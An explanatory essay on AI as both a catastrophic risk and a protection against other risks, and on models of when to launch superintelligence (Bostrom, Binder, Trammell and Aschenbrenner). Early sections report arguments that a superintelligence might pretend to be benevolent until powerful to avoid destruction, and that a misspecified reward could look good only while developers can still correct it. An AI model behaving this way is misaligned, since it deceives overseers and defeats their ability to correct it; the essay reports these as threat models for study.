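# AI as a threat and as a remedy for other global risks, and the cost of delaying it

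## Why AI is counted both as a danger and as a protection

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a global catastrophe, but it could also help prevent one. Many researchers who study large-scale dangers believe both, which gives them reasons for and against slowing AI development. Slower development allows more time to find and fix faults in AI systems. It also delays the medicines, defences and wealth that AI might supply, and leaves the world exposed for longer to pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that exist with or without AI. The debate over delay is largely about the size of these effects.

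Three terms recur throughout that debate. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity could recover from it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), sorted risks by their scope and by whether recovery is possible, and defined existential risks as those that are both global and terminal, meaning that recovery is impossible. Terminal risks of smaller scope include death for one person and genocide for one people. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe (or, for a single person, death) occurs, given that it has not yet occurred.

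Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* contrasts it with "narrow" AI, which is skilled only at specific tasks. A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

### The same abilities on both sides

To design a vaccine, an AI system has to predict which parts of a virus the immune system will recognise and how the virus might change to escape it. Someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous needs much the same predictions. A program that finds flaws in software is useful both to the owner, who can repair them, and to an intruder, who can get in through them. An AI adviser that can forecast how voters, ministers and rival states will react to a policy could help a government avoid a war, but it could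 also help a faction deceive the public and seize power.

AI systems that speed up research and raise economic output can also enable people to engineer bioweapons and hack critical infrastructure, according to *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (Hendrycks, 2025), which summarises a paper Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) treats this combination of benefit and danger as a recurring result of scientific understanding, and also finds it in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and geoengineering.

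When an AI ability helps both attackers and defenders, which side gains more depends on who gets it first and what else each side needs. A defender who knows of a software flaw still has to write a fix and get it installed on every affected machine, and someone who has the design of a pathogen still has to make it in a laboratory. The balance can therefore differ between dangers, and researchers have begun to measure it for particular ones.

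Vaccine research and flaw-finding become harmful when a person misuses them. An AI that acts on its own brings a further danger, because it may pursue goals that nobody meant to give it. *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates how this can happen with a story about the US Army, which wanted a neural network (a program that learns from examples) to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained the network on 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without, and it then classified another 100 correctly. But in the Army's own tests it did no better than chance. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky admits that the story may be apocryphal, but he considers this type of failure a serious practical concern for anyone who builds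 such networks.

He applies the example to a proposal for training AI to value human happiness by rewarding it when people smile. A weak system can get the reward only by making people smile. A much stronger one might manufacture enormous numbers of tiny pictures of smiling faces, if those also fit the pattern it had learned. Its developers would see good behaviour while they could still correct the system, and the fault would appear only once they no longer could.

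*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) argues that a superintelligence could endanger people without hating them, because they need energy and materials to live and it may have other uses for those resources. The paper adds that such a system might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful, since being destroyed would prevent it from reaching its goals. If that is right, good behaviour in testing is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Both arguments concern systems that did not exist when the paper appeared, and rest on reasoning about what goal-seeking systems would do.

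### AI as a help against other risks

Eliezer Yudkowsky drafted his 2008 chapter in 2006, when he worked at the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković published it in their volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Bostrom had already written in 2002 that AI could both help and harm, referring to the "unprecedented opportunities and risks" of machine intelligence and nanotechnology. Yudkowsky argued the point at length, at a time when, by his own account, there were no major works on the catastrophic risks of AI for him to cite.

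Yudkowsky argues that people misunderstand intelligence. They associate it with the gap between a professor and an average person, but the gap that matters is between humans and other animals. Humans had no special advantage in claws, teeth or armour, and came to dominate other species by inventing weapons, tools and institutions. An AI that exceeded humans as humans exceed mice would therefore have far more than book learning. He concludes that people who think of AI as a clever professor in a box underestimate both the good and the harm it could do.

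The chapter's most direct treatment of AI as a protection concerns the order in which technologies arrive. A small group can speed up a useful technology, but slowing a dangerous one takes the cooperation of most of those involved, and halting it tends to require everybody. So he asks which technologies people should prefer to face first, given their limited ability to speed up or slow down development. His example is molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical construction of machines atom by atom, which could produce weapons of great destructive power. An AI with the right goals would help considerably in controlling nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not help people give an AI the right goals. It might even make that harder, because it would supply enormous computing power, with which people could build an AI while understanding less about how it worked. He would therefore prefer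 AI to come first. The same reasoning applies to any other catastrophic danger that makes AI neither easier nor harder to build, because people who survived it would still face the danger from AI, while success with AI would help them with later dangers.

The chapter closes with a second argument, about survival over very long periods. Yudkowsky imagines a person who never ages but would still eventually die in an accident. To live a million years, that person would have to reduce the yearly chance of a fatal accident almost to zero. The human species is in the same position now that it has hydrogen bombs and laboratories able to make new viruses. At a hazard rate of one in 10,000 a year, the risk over a decade is only about 0.1%, but survival for a million years is all but impossible. For an even chance of lasting that long, the yearly rate has to stay below roughly one in 1.4 million. Yudkowsky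 doubts that human institutions could ever be so careful, and cites the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as one of the close calls. He sees smarter-than-human intelligence as the way out of this dangerous period, but also as "probably the single most dangerous risk we face".

This makes a case for building a superintelligence eventually, but does little to show that anyone should hurry. Almost any constant hazard is fatal over a million years, but a decision about delay concerns decades, and Yudkowsky allows that humanity might survive another century without help. The argument about order also favours AI only "all else being equal", and that condition covers the chance of getting AI wrong, which would leave nobody for it to protect. He gives no figure for that chance or for any of the others. In the chapter he asks for early work on "Friendly AI", his name for AI whose goals are reliably benevolent.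 Four years later, in a similar tone, he and his colleagues listed the eradication of disease and the avoidance of nuclear war among the things a smarter AI could help with. They noted that these benefits, along with AI's competitive advantages, would make a treaty restricting it hard to enforce.

Much of the chapter also assumes that AI could arrive abruptly. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own design would get better at improving it with each round, a process he called an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky compares this to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium at a steady pace. The reaction could not sustain itself until about the 57th layer, when each splitting atom could set off, on average, at least one more. If AI behaves like this, one system brings both the danger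 and the help, nearly together and in a short time. If AI improves gradually, people meet both in stages, with some misuse, some new defences and some warning.

Even a well-behaved superintelligence might not take care of every other risk. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a burst of AI-driven progress would bring many challenges besides the AI's own goals, and that people cannot always leave these for later AI systems to solve. An obvious reason is that a new weapon could become available before the AI that could defend against it, which would put defenders at a disadvantage. This is the reverse of Yudkowsky's point about nanotechnology.

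### Risks that build up and risks taken once

Much of the argument about delay relies on a distinction between state risks and step risks from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The philosopher Toby Ord preferred to call step risks "transition risks" in *The Precipice* (2020). A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. The EA Forum's entry *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as its example. If nobody can deflect them, each additional year adds to the chance that a large one will have struck. A transition risk comes from making a change, such as launching a superintelligence, however long the world waits first.

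Suppose war, disease and other existing dangers together have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Over a century, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. Suppose also that launching a superintelligence carries a one-time 10% risk of catastrophe, which is close to the century's accumulated risk. Delaying the launch prolongs exposure to the existing dangers, but people can use the time to make the launch safer.

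Whether delaying the launch of AI reduces total risk depends on how much safer the delay makes the launch. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that launching today carries a 10% risk and that waiting ten years first exposes the world to about a 1% risk from other dangers. Suppose also that a successful launch would end all those dangers, which is a generous assumption about AI. If research during the decade lowers the launch risk to 8%, the total risk is about 8.9%, and the delay is worthwhile. If research lowers it only to 9.5%, the total is about 10.4%, and the delay does more harm than good. To break even, the launch risk must fall by roughly 0.9 percentage points over the decade. A higher yearly risk from other dangers would raise that threshold, and an AI that removed only some of those dangers would lower it.

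The EA Forum entry draws no general presumption for or against postponing a transition risk, and the arithmetic supports this. The entry also infers that most existential risk comes from transitions, because natural dangers tend to be state risks, while man-made dangers, which it considers much larger in total, tend to be transition risks. That inference is shaky, because nuclear war is man-made and the danger of it accumulates for as long as countries keep their arsenals.

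AI falls partly into each class. Launching a superintelligence is a transition, but the risk that somebody will use an existing model to make a weapon or break into a power grid is present every year that such models are in circulation. Halting the development of more capable systems would delay the launch, but the cumulative risk of misuse of existing models would keep growing unless defences improved.

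### Whose interests count

Two people who agree on every probability may still disagree about delay because they value the outcomes differently. A person-affecting view, as the term is used here, counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, the loss of future generations does not make extinction worse, and a long delay is bad because many existing people will die before the benefits arrive.

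An impersonal view also counts people who may never exist. Extinction would prevent all later generations from living, so on this view even a small reduction in its probability can justify delaying AI for a long time.

The capabilities at issue already exist in part. In early 2023 the best models did little better than random guessing on difficult science questions, but Forethought notes that their successors outscored experts with doctorates. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. In September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the level of cyber capability it labels "Critical". Whether such models amount to AGI is disputed, and superintelligence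 as defined above does not yet exist.

These questions have led to four positions on timing. Some hold that people now alive have so much to gain from superintelligence, and are so sure to die without it, that a substantial risk is worth taking soon. Bostrom (2026) makes this case from the person-affecting view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Others argue that delay is itself dangerous because it prolongs humanity's exposure to risks that AI could reduce. A third group would stop the development of more capable systems until developers can show that those systems are safe. A fourth group favors controlled development, in which work continues at a limited speed and developers try to bring protective technologies into use before dangerous ones.

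## The case for building it soon, for the sake of people alive today

Bostrom puts the number of people who die of disease, ageing and other causes at about 170,000 a day. A superintelligence that did what its makers intended could speed up medical research enormously, cure the diseases that kill most people and perhaps restore the old to youthful health. If so, each year of delay deprives tens of millions of people of the chance of a much longer life. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could just as well maintain that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

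Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to operating on a patient with advanced heart disease, whereas opponents of rapid development sometimes compare it to Russian roulette. Without a bypass, the patient might live for several more months, with a small daily risk of death that keeps growing. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death but offers many healthier years if it succeeds. A sensible patient would ask how dangerous the operation is now, how fast surgeons are improving and how long the heart is likely to last. Bostrom uses his models to examine the same questions about superintelligence.

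The comparison suits a person who cares only about living longer, but it suits humanity less well, because a patient who dies in surgery leaves other people behind, while a failed launch could kill everyone at once, including those who would have refused the risk. Bostrom deliberately sets aside the loss of future generations by adopting the person-affecting view, and he leaves the impersonal view for later work. He also keeps to what he calls "mundane" considerations, which leaves out the possibility that the world is a simulation, the moral status of digital minds, dealings with aliens, and other matters that he thinks important but harder to handle. He treats the launch as a single event, although he expects that AI may enter the economy gradually.

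### Launching now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, the only choices are to launch superintelligence immediately or never. Without superintelligence, he assumes the average person would live another 40 years, roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). After a successful launch, he assumes everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. When the yearly death rate is constant, the average remaining life is one divided by that rate, or about 1,400 years in this case.

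If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means when x is below about 97%. The limit falls quickly if AI adds less life. If a successful launch gave people only 20 more years, so that they could expect 60 instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

Better health and greater wealth would raise the limit on x further. In the general model, m0 is the yearly hazard of death before the launch, m1 is the hazard after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 are the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching increases quality-adjusted life expectancy when x is below 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0). If a successful launch adds 20 years of life, making each year after it twice as good raises the limit from 33% to 67%.

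Bostrom considers 1,400 years a cautious figure, because a superintelligence could also reduce accidents, infections and suicide. He points out that x is the chance of extinction, and the tolerable chance of a superintelligence having the wrong goals is higher still, because it might leave some people alive. But he also assumes that everybody gets the treatment, which critics questioned on LessWrong, a forum where he posted the paper. If only one person in fifty received the extra centuries and the rest lived on as before, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 67 years, and the highest tolerable chance of extinction would drop from 97% to about 40%.

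Another reader objected to what the 97% implies. In a footnote, Bostrom lets x stand for the expected share of humanity that the launch kills. The model then gives a 97% chance that everyone dies the same value as killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The reader argued that most people would find the certain killing horrifying, and that the gamble is worse because it may leave nobody alive to continue humanity.

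Bostrom replied that the model only identifies when life expectancy rises, and does not show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting a technology advance, even if the expected outcomes are the same. He is right about the model, so the 97% figure is poor evidence for any policy. His moral distinction is less persuasive, because people who launch a system they expect to kill everyone are doing more than letting a technology advance.

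### Choosing a date

Most people who want delay do not want to give up superintelligence for good. They want time to make it safer. Bostrom's timing model weighs the falling danger of a launch against the deaths that occur in the meantime, using these quantities:

- t is the number of years until the launch, and t* is the best value of t;
- m0 is the yearly hazard of death before the launch, 1/40 or 0.025;
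- m1 is the yearly hazard of death after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007;
- p0 is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone;
- g is the fraction by which safety work reduces that chance each year, and r = −ln(1 − g) expresses the same rate in continuous form.

The risk of a launch at time t is p0 × e^(−rt). A person's expected remaining years are then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−rt))/m1

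The part before the plus sign is the number of years a person can expect to live before the launch. The part after it multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that the launch succeeds, and then by the 1,400 years that follow success. To find the best date, set the derivative of E(t) to zero and cancel the common factors:

p0·e^(−rt) = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

The left side is the risk at the moment of launch. The rule is therefore to wait until the risk has fallen to the level on the right, and then to go ahead. Solving for t gives

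t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the risk is already low enough and the best date is now.

Suppose the starting risk is 50% and research lowers it by 20% a year. Then r is about 0.223, and the risk at which to launch is 0.0243/0.248, or about 9.8%, which is reached after about 7.3 years. Waiting until then raises life expectancy from 700 years, for a launch today, to about 1,059. Waiting 30 years would bring the risk below 0.1%, but in the model more than half of the people now alive would have died by then. Life expectancy would be about 682 years, slightly worse than with a launch today. If the starting risk is 5%, it is already below 9.8%, so in the model it is best to launch immediately.

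The rule sets the level of risk at which to launch, rather than a number of years to wait, so the remaining wait shrinks as safety work lowers the risk. In the 50% case, 4.3 years of waiting remain after three years of safety work. This answers a LessWrong reader's worry that someone who repeated the calculation every year would get the same wait each time and never launch.

The best wait depends on how fast safety progresses. The table shows the best wait for a starting risk of 50%, first in the basic model and then with two changes to how people value future life.

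| Yearly fall in risk | Basic model | Future years discounted at 3% | Discounted at 3%, life after launch twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | 29.1 years | launch at once |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |

In the basic model, both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If research lowers the risk by only 1% a year, waiting reduces it too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime. If research lowers the risk by 90% a year, a wait of less than two years is enough. With no progress, launching at once is better than never launching even at a 95% risk, because a 5% chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 70 years. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, and longer only when the starting risk is very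 high and progress is fairly slow.

The model's constant death rate before the launch is a weak point. With an average of 40 years of life remaining, 2.5% of people in the model die every year, starting with the first. In reality, 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.76% of a world population of some 8.2 billion. The rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but the model still overstates deaths during a short delay, at first by a factor of more than three. With a constant death rate of 0.76% a year, the wait in the worked case would grow from 7.3 years to 12.6, and a starting risk of 5% would justify waiting 2.3 years. A model with realistic ages would give answers in between.

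### How values change the answer

Discounting future life means giving a year less weight the later it comes. Bostrom's model already includes the risk of dying first, so he discounts only for pure impatience, at a yearly rate ρ. The best date becomes t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + ρ + r)/(m0 − m1)], and the wait gets longer because the distant centuries that make a launch attractive count for little once discounted. In the worked case, a 3% rate lengthens the wait only from 7.3 years to 7.8. The change is much larger where safety progress is slow. For a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's tables show a wait of 29 years with a 3% discount rate and 56 years with a 5% rate, compared with no wait in the basic model.

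Discounting also changes the choice between building it now and never building it. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years of life counts as about 33 years, and an expected 40 years counts as about 18. The highest risk worth taking then falls from 97% to about 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year.

The better life would be after the launch, the less time people should wait for it. If each year after it is worth twice as much as a year before, and the discount rate is 3%, the wait in the worked case shrinks from 7.8 years to 5.6. But Bostrom shows that, however good life becomes, people should still wait while the risk of a launch exceeds (m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r). That threshold is about 20% in the worked case, so a wait of about four years would be justified even if life after the launch were infinitely good.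 This is because, once that life is far better than the present one, only the chance of reaching it matters, and waiting raises that chance as long as the risk is falling fast enough.

Impatience can also shorten the optimal wait before launch if life afterwards is better, because an impatient person wants that better life sooner. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, and life twice as good after launch, the optimal wait in Bostrom's tables drops from 7.7 years at a 1.5% discount rate to 5.7 years at 5%. But with a starting risk of 80% that falls by 1% a year, the same increase in the discount rate lengthens the wait from about 22 years to 31.

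All these calculations treat 1,400 years of life as worth 35 times as much as 40 years, which few people would accept. Most would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately, even if offered $10,000 to take it. Bostrom therefore tries a utility function, u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), in which x is the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years and γ measures how quickly extra years lose value. He sets γ at 0.26, based on estimates from health economics. The recommended waits then become longer and fewer cases call for an immediate launch, though the risk at launch falls only somewhat. In the undiscounted choice between launching now and never launching, a γ of 0.26 lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to about 93%.

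That is a small correction, and it rests on a long extrapolation. People in health studies weigh ordinary lifespans, and it is uncertain whether the same curve describes how anyone would value a thousandth year. Bostrom notes that in a related model by the economist Charles Jones, the answer depends heavily on how fast the value of extra goods declines.

### People who can wait and people who cannot

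A population average hides large differences between people. In the worked case, a person with eight years left to live does best if the launch comes in about 1.5 years, while a person with 60 years left does best if it comes in about nine. Even nine years understates how long young people can wait without losing out, because a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that the model assumes after a launch. A launch would not lower that person's risk of death until ageing began to raise it.

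Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait for better odds. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, should then prefer an earlier launch too. The poor have less time on average, he argues, even though poor countries have younger populations. Life expectancy at birth in the richest countries can exceed that in the poorest by more than 25 years, and counting the remaining years of people now alive narrows the gap but does not close it. He gives no figure for how much earlier the launch should be.

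The argument also depends on how age affects who counts as badly off. If having few years left makes people badly off, the old deserve more weight and the best launch date is earlier. The same is true, at least in rich countries, if having a short total lifespan makes people badly off. People of about 80 in those countries may have the shortest expected lifespans, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and the very oldest have already outlived most others. But if a life is essentially complete at about 70 and later years add little, the young have the most to lose from a failed launch and the old have little to gain from a successful one, so the best date is much later.

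Bostrom rejects this last view. He thinks it seems plausible only because old age now brings illness, loneliness and loss of independence, which superintelligence is supposed to cure. He cites a 1998 study by Joel Tsevat and colleagues, in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but not that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to do so. Bostrom discusses the concern for grandchildren separately and expects it to roughly cancel out, because young people also love their parents and grandparents.

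He then allows for safety research that speeds up once there is a finished system to study, and for tests before launch. With these included, he favors reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

### Others who fear the cost of delay

Before these models appeared, the investor Marc Andreessen claimed in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. He did not estimate how many such deaths there would be or weigh them against the deaths that AI might cause.

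A defender of Bostrom's paper made a more careful version of the argument on LessWrong. The defender argued that a government that forcibly delays a cure harms the people who die without it, much as a gunman harms a patient by stopping the surgeon. The defender also objected to giving every possible future person full weight, because there could be so many of them that everyone now alive would hardly count. But the defender admitted that this case for speed depends largely on the risk from AI being low, whereas some of Bostrom's models favour a launch even when the risk is high.

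*Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is one of the best-known statements of the hope for fast medical progress. Amodei imagined AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom criticises both Amodei and Bostrom for encouraging haste, though he acknowledges that Amodei's later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* lists many dangers.

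### What people want besides a longer life

Haggstrom objects first that Bostrom's paper considers only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number who might live in the far future. He finds it almost as striking that most of the analysis measures people's well-being rather than their actual preferences. He expects that few ordinary people would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and that most would think the question mad. One could reply that people are confused about their own interests, and that the models describe what they would want on reflection. Haggstrom regards this reply as paternalism, and as an especially bad kind when it means accepting a high chance that everyone dies. He also faults the paper for not discussing consent.

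He offers no survey to support his guess about the answers, but the guess is plausible, and it points to preferences the models leave out. Many people want their children to outlive them and humanity to survive. A person-affecting view could count these preferences, since the people who hold them already exist. Bostrom has chosen a narrow version of that view, which counts only the length and quality of people's own lives.

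Readers on LessWrong raised the same problem, and Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He replied that the wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis of extinction risk, which he had put off. Some people also want to live in a world they understand, and he thought AI might help by explaining it better. He answered the complaint that a planner seems to be deciding for the patient by saying that a patient normally makes the final decision, and that working out the trade-offs can inform that decision whoever makes it.

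The preferences he left for later could change the result a great deal. One critic supposed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the worked case, this modest concern for the future would roughly double the acceptable wait, from 7.3 years to about 15, and cut the risk at launch from 9.8% to about 1.7%.

Other critics thought the choice of moral view had already decided the conclusion. They argued that if only existing people count, and only AI can save them from ageing, a large gamble will look attractive whatever the details. The same reasoning could have led any earlier generation to risk human extinction for a slim chance of living for centuries. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He sees it as one part of a more complex position, or one group in a "moral parliament", and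 thinks it is worth working out what each part implies. He added that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might live in the future.

His description of governments is fair, but it applies to a different objection. People can care less about future generations than about themselves and still think it would be terrible if there were no future generations. The models give that loss no weight.

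Haggstrom also suspects a "motte-and-bailey", the tactic of advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that humanity should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows from a particular moral view. Bostrom conceded on LessWrong that people might well quote his work this way. He writes in the paper that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and the subtitle mentions existing people. But he also calls surgery the appropriate analogy for superintelligence without repeating the condition the analogy depends on.

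### Outcomes and treatments outside the models

In the models, a failed launch kills everyone immediately. Several readers on LessWrong pointed out that failure could be worse than that. A superintelligence, or a small group controlling one, might keep everyone else alive in lasting misery or servitude. Such a life could be worse than no life, so any serious chance of it would lower the risk that people should accept. It would also weaken the comparison with surgery, because failed operations do not usually lead to centuries of suffering.

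Critics also asked about ways to save lives without superintelligence, and Bostrom does consider a fall in death rates before it is launched. If people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years for AI to become very safe. Most people could then expect to survive the wait, and no more would die than during a delay of less than ten years at present death rates. But he does not estimate how likely such an advance is, and he assumes none in his main results.

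Some readers proposed cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom thought it at least somewhat likely that existing methods preserve people well enough for later revival, but noted that almost nobody uses them. He expected more people to accept anti-ageing treatments, though progress on those had been slow and a worldwide effect would be hard to achieve if they were expensive. He agreed that if either approach succeeded, it would be best to wait longer before launching superintelligence, and he suggested that less capable AI might speed up the medical research. If it did, people could get part of the benefit that justifies launching superintelligence without taking the risk, and the case for an early launch would be considerably weaker.

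## The case that waiting is dangerous because of other risks

People who want AI sooner can also argue that it could help humanity survive. A nuclear war or an engineered virus could end civilisation during a delay, and a well-behaved superintelligence might have prevented it. A long wait could therefore be a mistake even for someone who cares mainly about future generations and gives no weight to extending the lives of people now alive. But humanity is much less likely to die out in a given year than any one person is to die, so this argument justifies far less risk from AI than Bostrom's does.

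### The best date when only survival counts

Bostrom credits a minimal version of this timing problem to Binder, who published it in 2021. Binder looks for the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of surviving in the long run. He assumes that a successful launch ends every other existential risk and that a failed one causes extinction. The model needs three quantities:

- b is the background extinction rate, the yearly chance that something other than the launch wipes out humanity;
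- x0 is the chance that a launch today would fail;
- r is the rate at which safety work lowers that chance.

Humanity reaches year t with probability e^(−bt), and a launch in that year succeeds with probability 1 − x0·e^(−rt). The overall chance of success is therefore

W(t) = e^(−bt) × (1 − x0·e^(−rt))

Let x be the launch risk that remains at time t. Waiting a little longer lowers that risk at a rate of r·x. It also costs b × (1 − x), because a background disaster could strike first and prevent a launch that would have succeeded. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain exceeds the cost, and the two are equal when

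x = b/(b + r)

Suppose the background rate is 0.1% a year and, as in Bostrom's worked case, the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 20% a year, so that r is again about 0.223. The rule is then to launch when the risk has fallen to about 0.45%, which takes about 21 years. Waiting until then gives humanity about a 97.5% chance of long-term survival, compared with 50% if it launches today.

If b is instead the yearly chance that an individual dies, which Bostrom sets at 2.5%, the acceptable risk rises to about 10%, almost exactly the threshold from his timing formula. With the actual death rate of about 0.76% a year, the acceptable risk would be about 3%. Launching after 7.3 years, the best date for the average living person in Bostrom's version of this case, would give humanity only about a 90% chance of survival.

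Launching too early does more damage in this example than launching too late. If people waited 50 years instead of 21, the chance of survival would fall only from 97.5% to about 95%. Someone unsure of the right date should therefore lean towards a later one, at least while research is lowering the risk this quickly.

Even slow safety progress can justify a long wait. If the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's basic model favors launching at once, but Binder's rule calls for waiting about 170 years, given a background risk of 0.1% a year. Launching immediately would be best at any risk short of certain failure only if safety progress stopped altogether. In that case, waiting would not make AI any safer, and a constant background risk would eventually kill everyone.

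The assumption that AI would end all other dangers favours an early launch. If AI only lowered the background rate from b to c, the launch risk that maximises the expected length of humanity's future would be (b − c)/(b + r). If AI halved a background rate of 0.1%, that launch risk would be only about 0.22%, and the wait would grow from 21 years to 24.

Binder also considers a government that cares mostly about its own survival. If it thought it had a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, it would launch once the risk of launching fell to about 4.3%, nearly ten times the level that is best for humanity in the worked case. Sharing a safety technique that cut this risk from 8% to 4% could then backfire, because the government would launch instead of waiting.

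### Total risk as the area under a curve

Binder's main example treats the background rate as constant. *Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), lets the danger change as technology advances and works out when faster progress of every kind would make humanity safer. Aschenbrenner had already argued in *Securing posterity*, an essay in the magazine Works in Progress, that stagnation is the dangerous choice and that growth leads to safety.

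In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Nuclear weapons raise it, for example, and vaccines lower it. On a graph of the hazard rate over time, the area under the curve is the cumulative risk, X. The chance that humanity never destroys itself is e^(−X). An area of 0.1 gives about a 90% chance of survival, an area of 1 gives about 37%, and an infinite area makes catastrophe certain.

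Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add up the same area by level of technology instead of by year:

X = ∫ δ(A) × 1/(dA/dt) dA

Here A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the hazard rate at that level, and dA/dt is the speed at which technology advances. Each level contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time people spend there. Suppose one stretch of technology carries a hazard of 0.2% a year and lasts 50 years. It adds 0.1 to the area. If people pass through it twice as fast, in 25 years, it adds only 0.05, and the chance of surviving it rises from about 90% to 95%.

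Faster progress can therefore look dangerous while making people safer in the long run. If new inventions are raising the hazard rate, faster progress makes it rise sooner, and people living at the time may conclude, wrongly in this model, that they should slow down. If the total area under the hazard curve is finite, passing through any part of it faster makes it smaller. If the area is infinite, humanity is doomed and a temporary burst of speed doesn't change that, though a permanent increase in speed might, by making the area finite.

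Under permanent stagnation, the hazard rate stays where it is, so the area under the hazard curve grows without limit and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might have been much lower then, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if the world were reset often enough, they would eventually fail to survive one.

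This is a good argument against stopping technology forever, but a weak one against a pause. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, it takes almost 700 years for the chance of catastrophe to reach one half. In the paper's own example, jumping ten years ahead in all technology would raise the chance of long-term survival only from about 65% to 65.7%. By the same reasoning, halting all technology for ten years at today's hazard rate would lower that chance by about 0.65 percentage points. If those ten years cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by several percentage points, the halt would be well worth it.

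### Why a richer society might buy more safety

Nothing in the simple model shows that the hazard rate will ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the danger, for example by banning risky production methods or paying for systems that detect pandemics. The hazard rate becomes

δ = k × A^α × x^β

where A is now the most that society could consume, x is the share of it that people actually consume, and k is a constant. The exponent α measures how much new technology raises the danger if people take no extra precautions. The exponent β measures how much the danger falls when they consume a smaller share. The authors assume that β is larger than α, so that a society can always make itself safer by holding its consumption steady and spending all further growth on protection.

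In this model, a poor society spends nothing on safety, because each bit of consumption matters a great deal and the future it would protect is not yet worth much. As people grow richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives, while the future they could lose becomes more valuable. They start to give up consumption for safety, and the hazard rate peaks and then falls. This pattern is called an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar rise and fall for inequality. Expecting faster growth also leads people to spend more on safety now, because they have a better future to protect.

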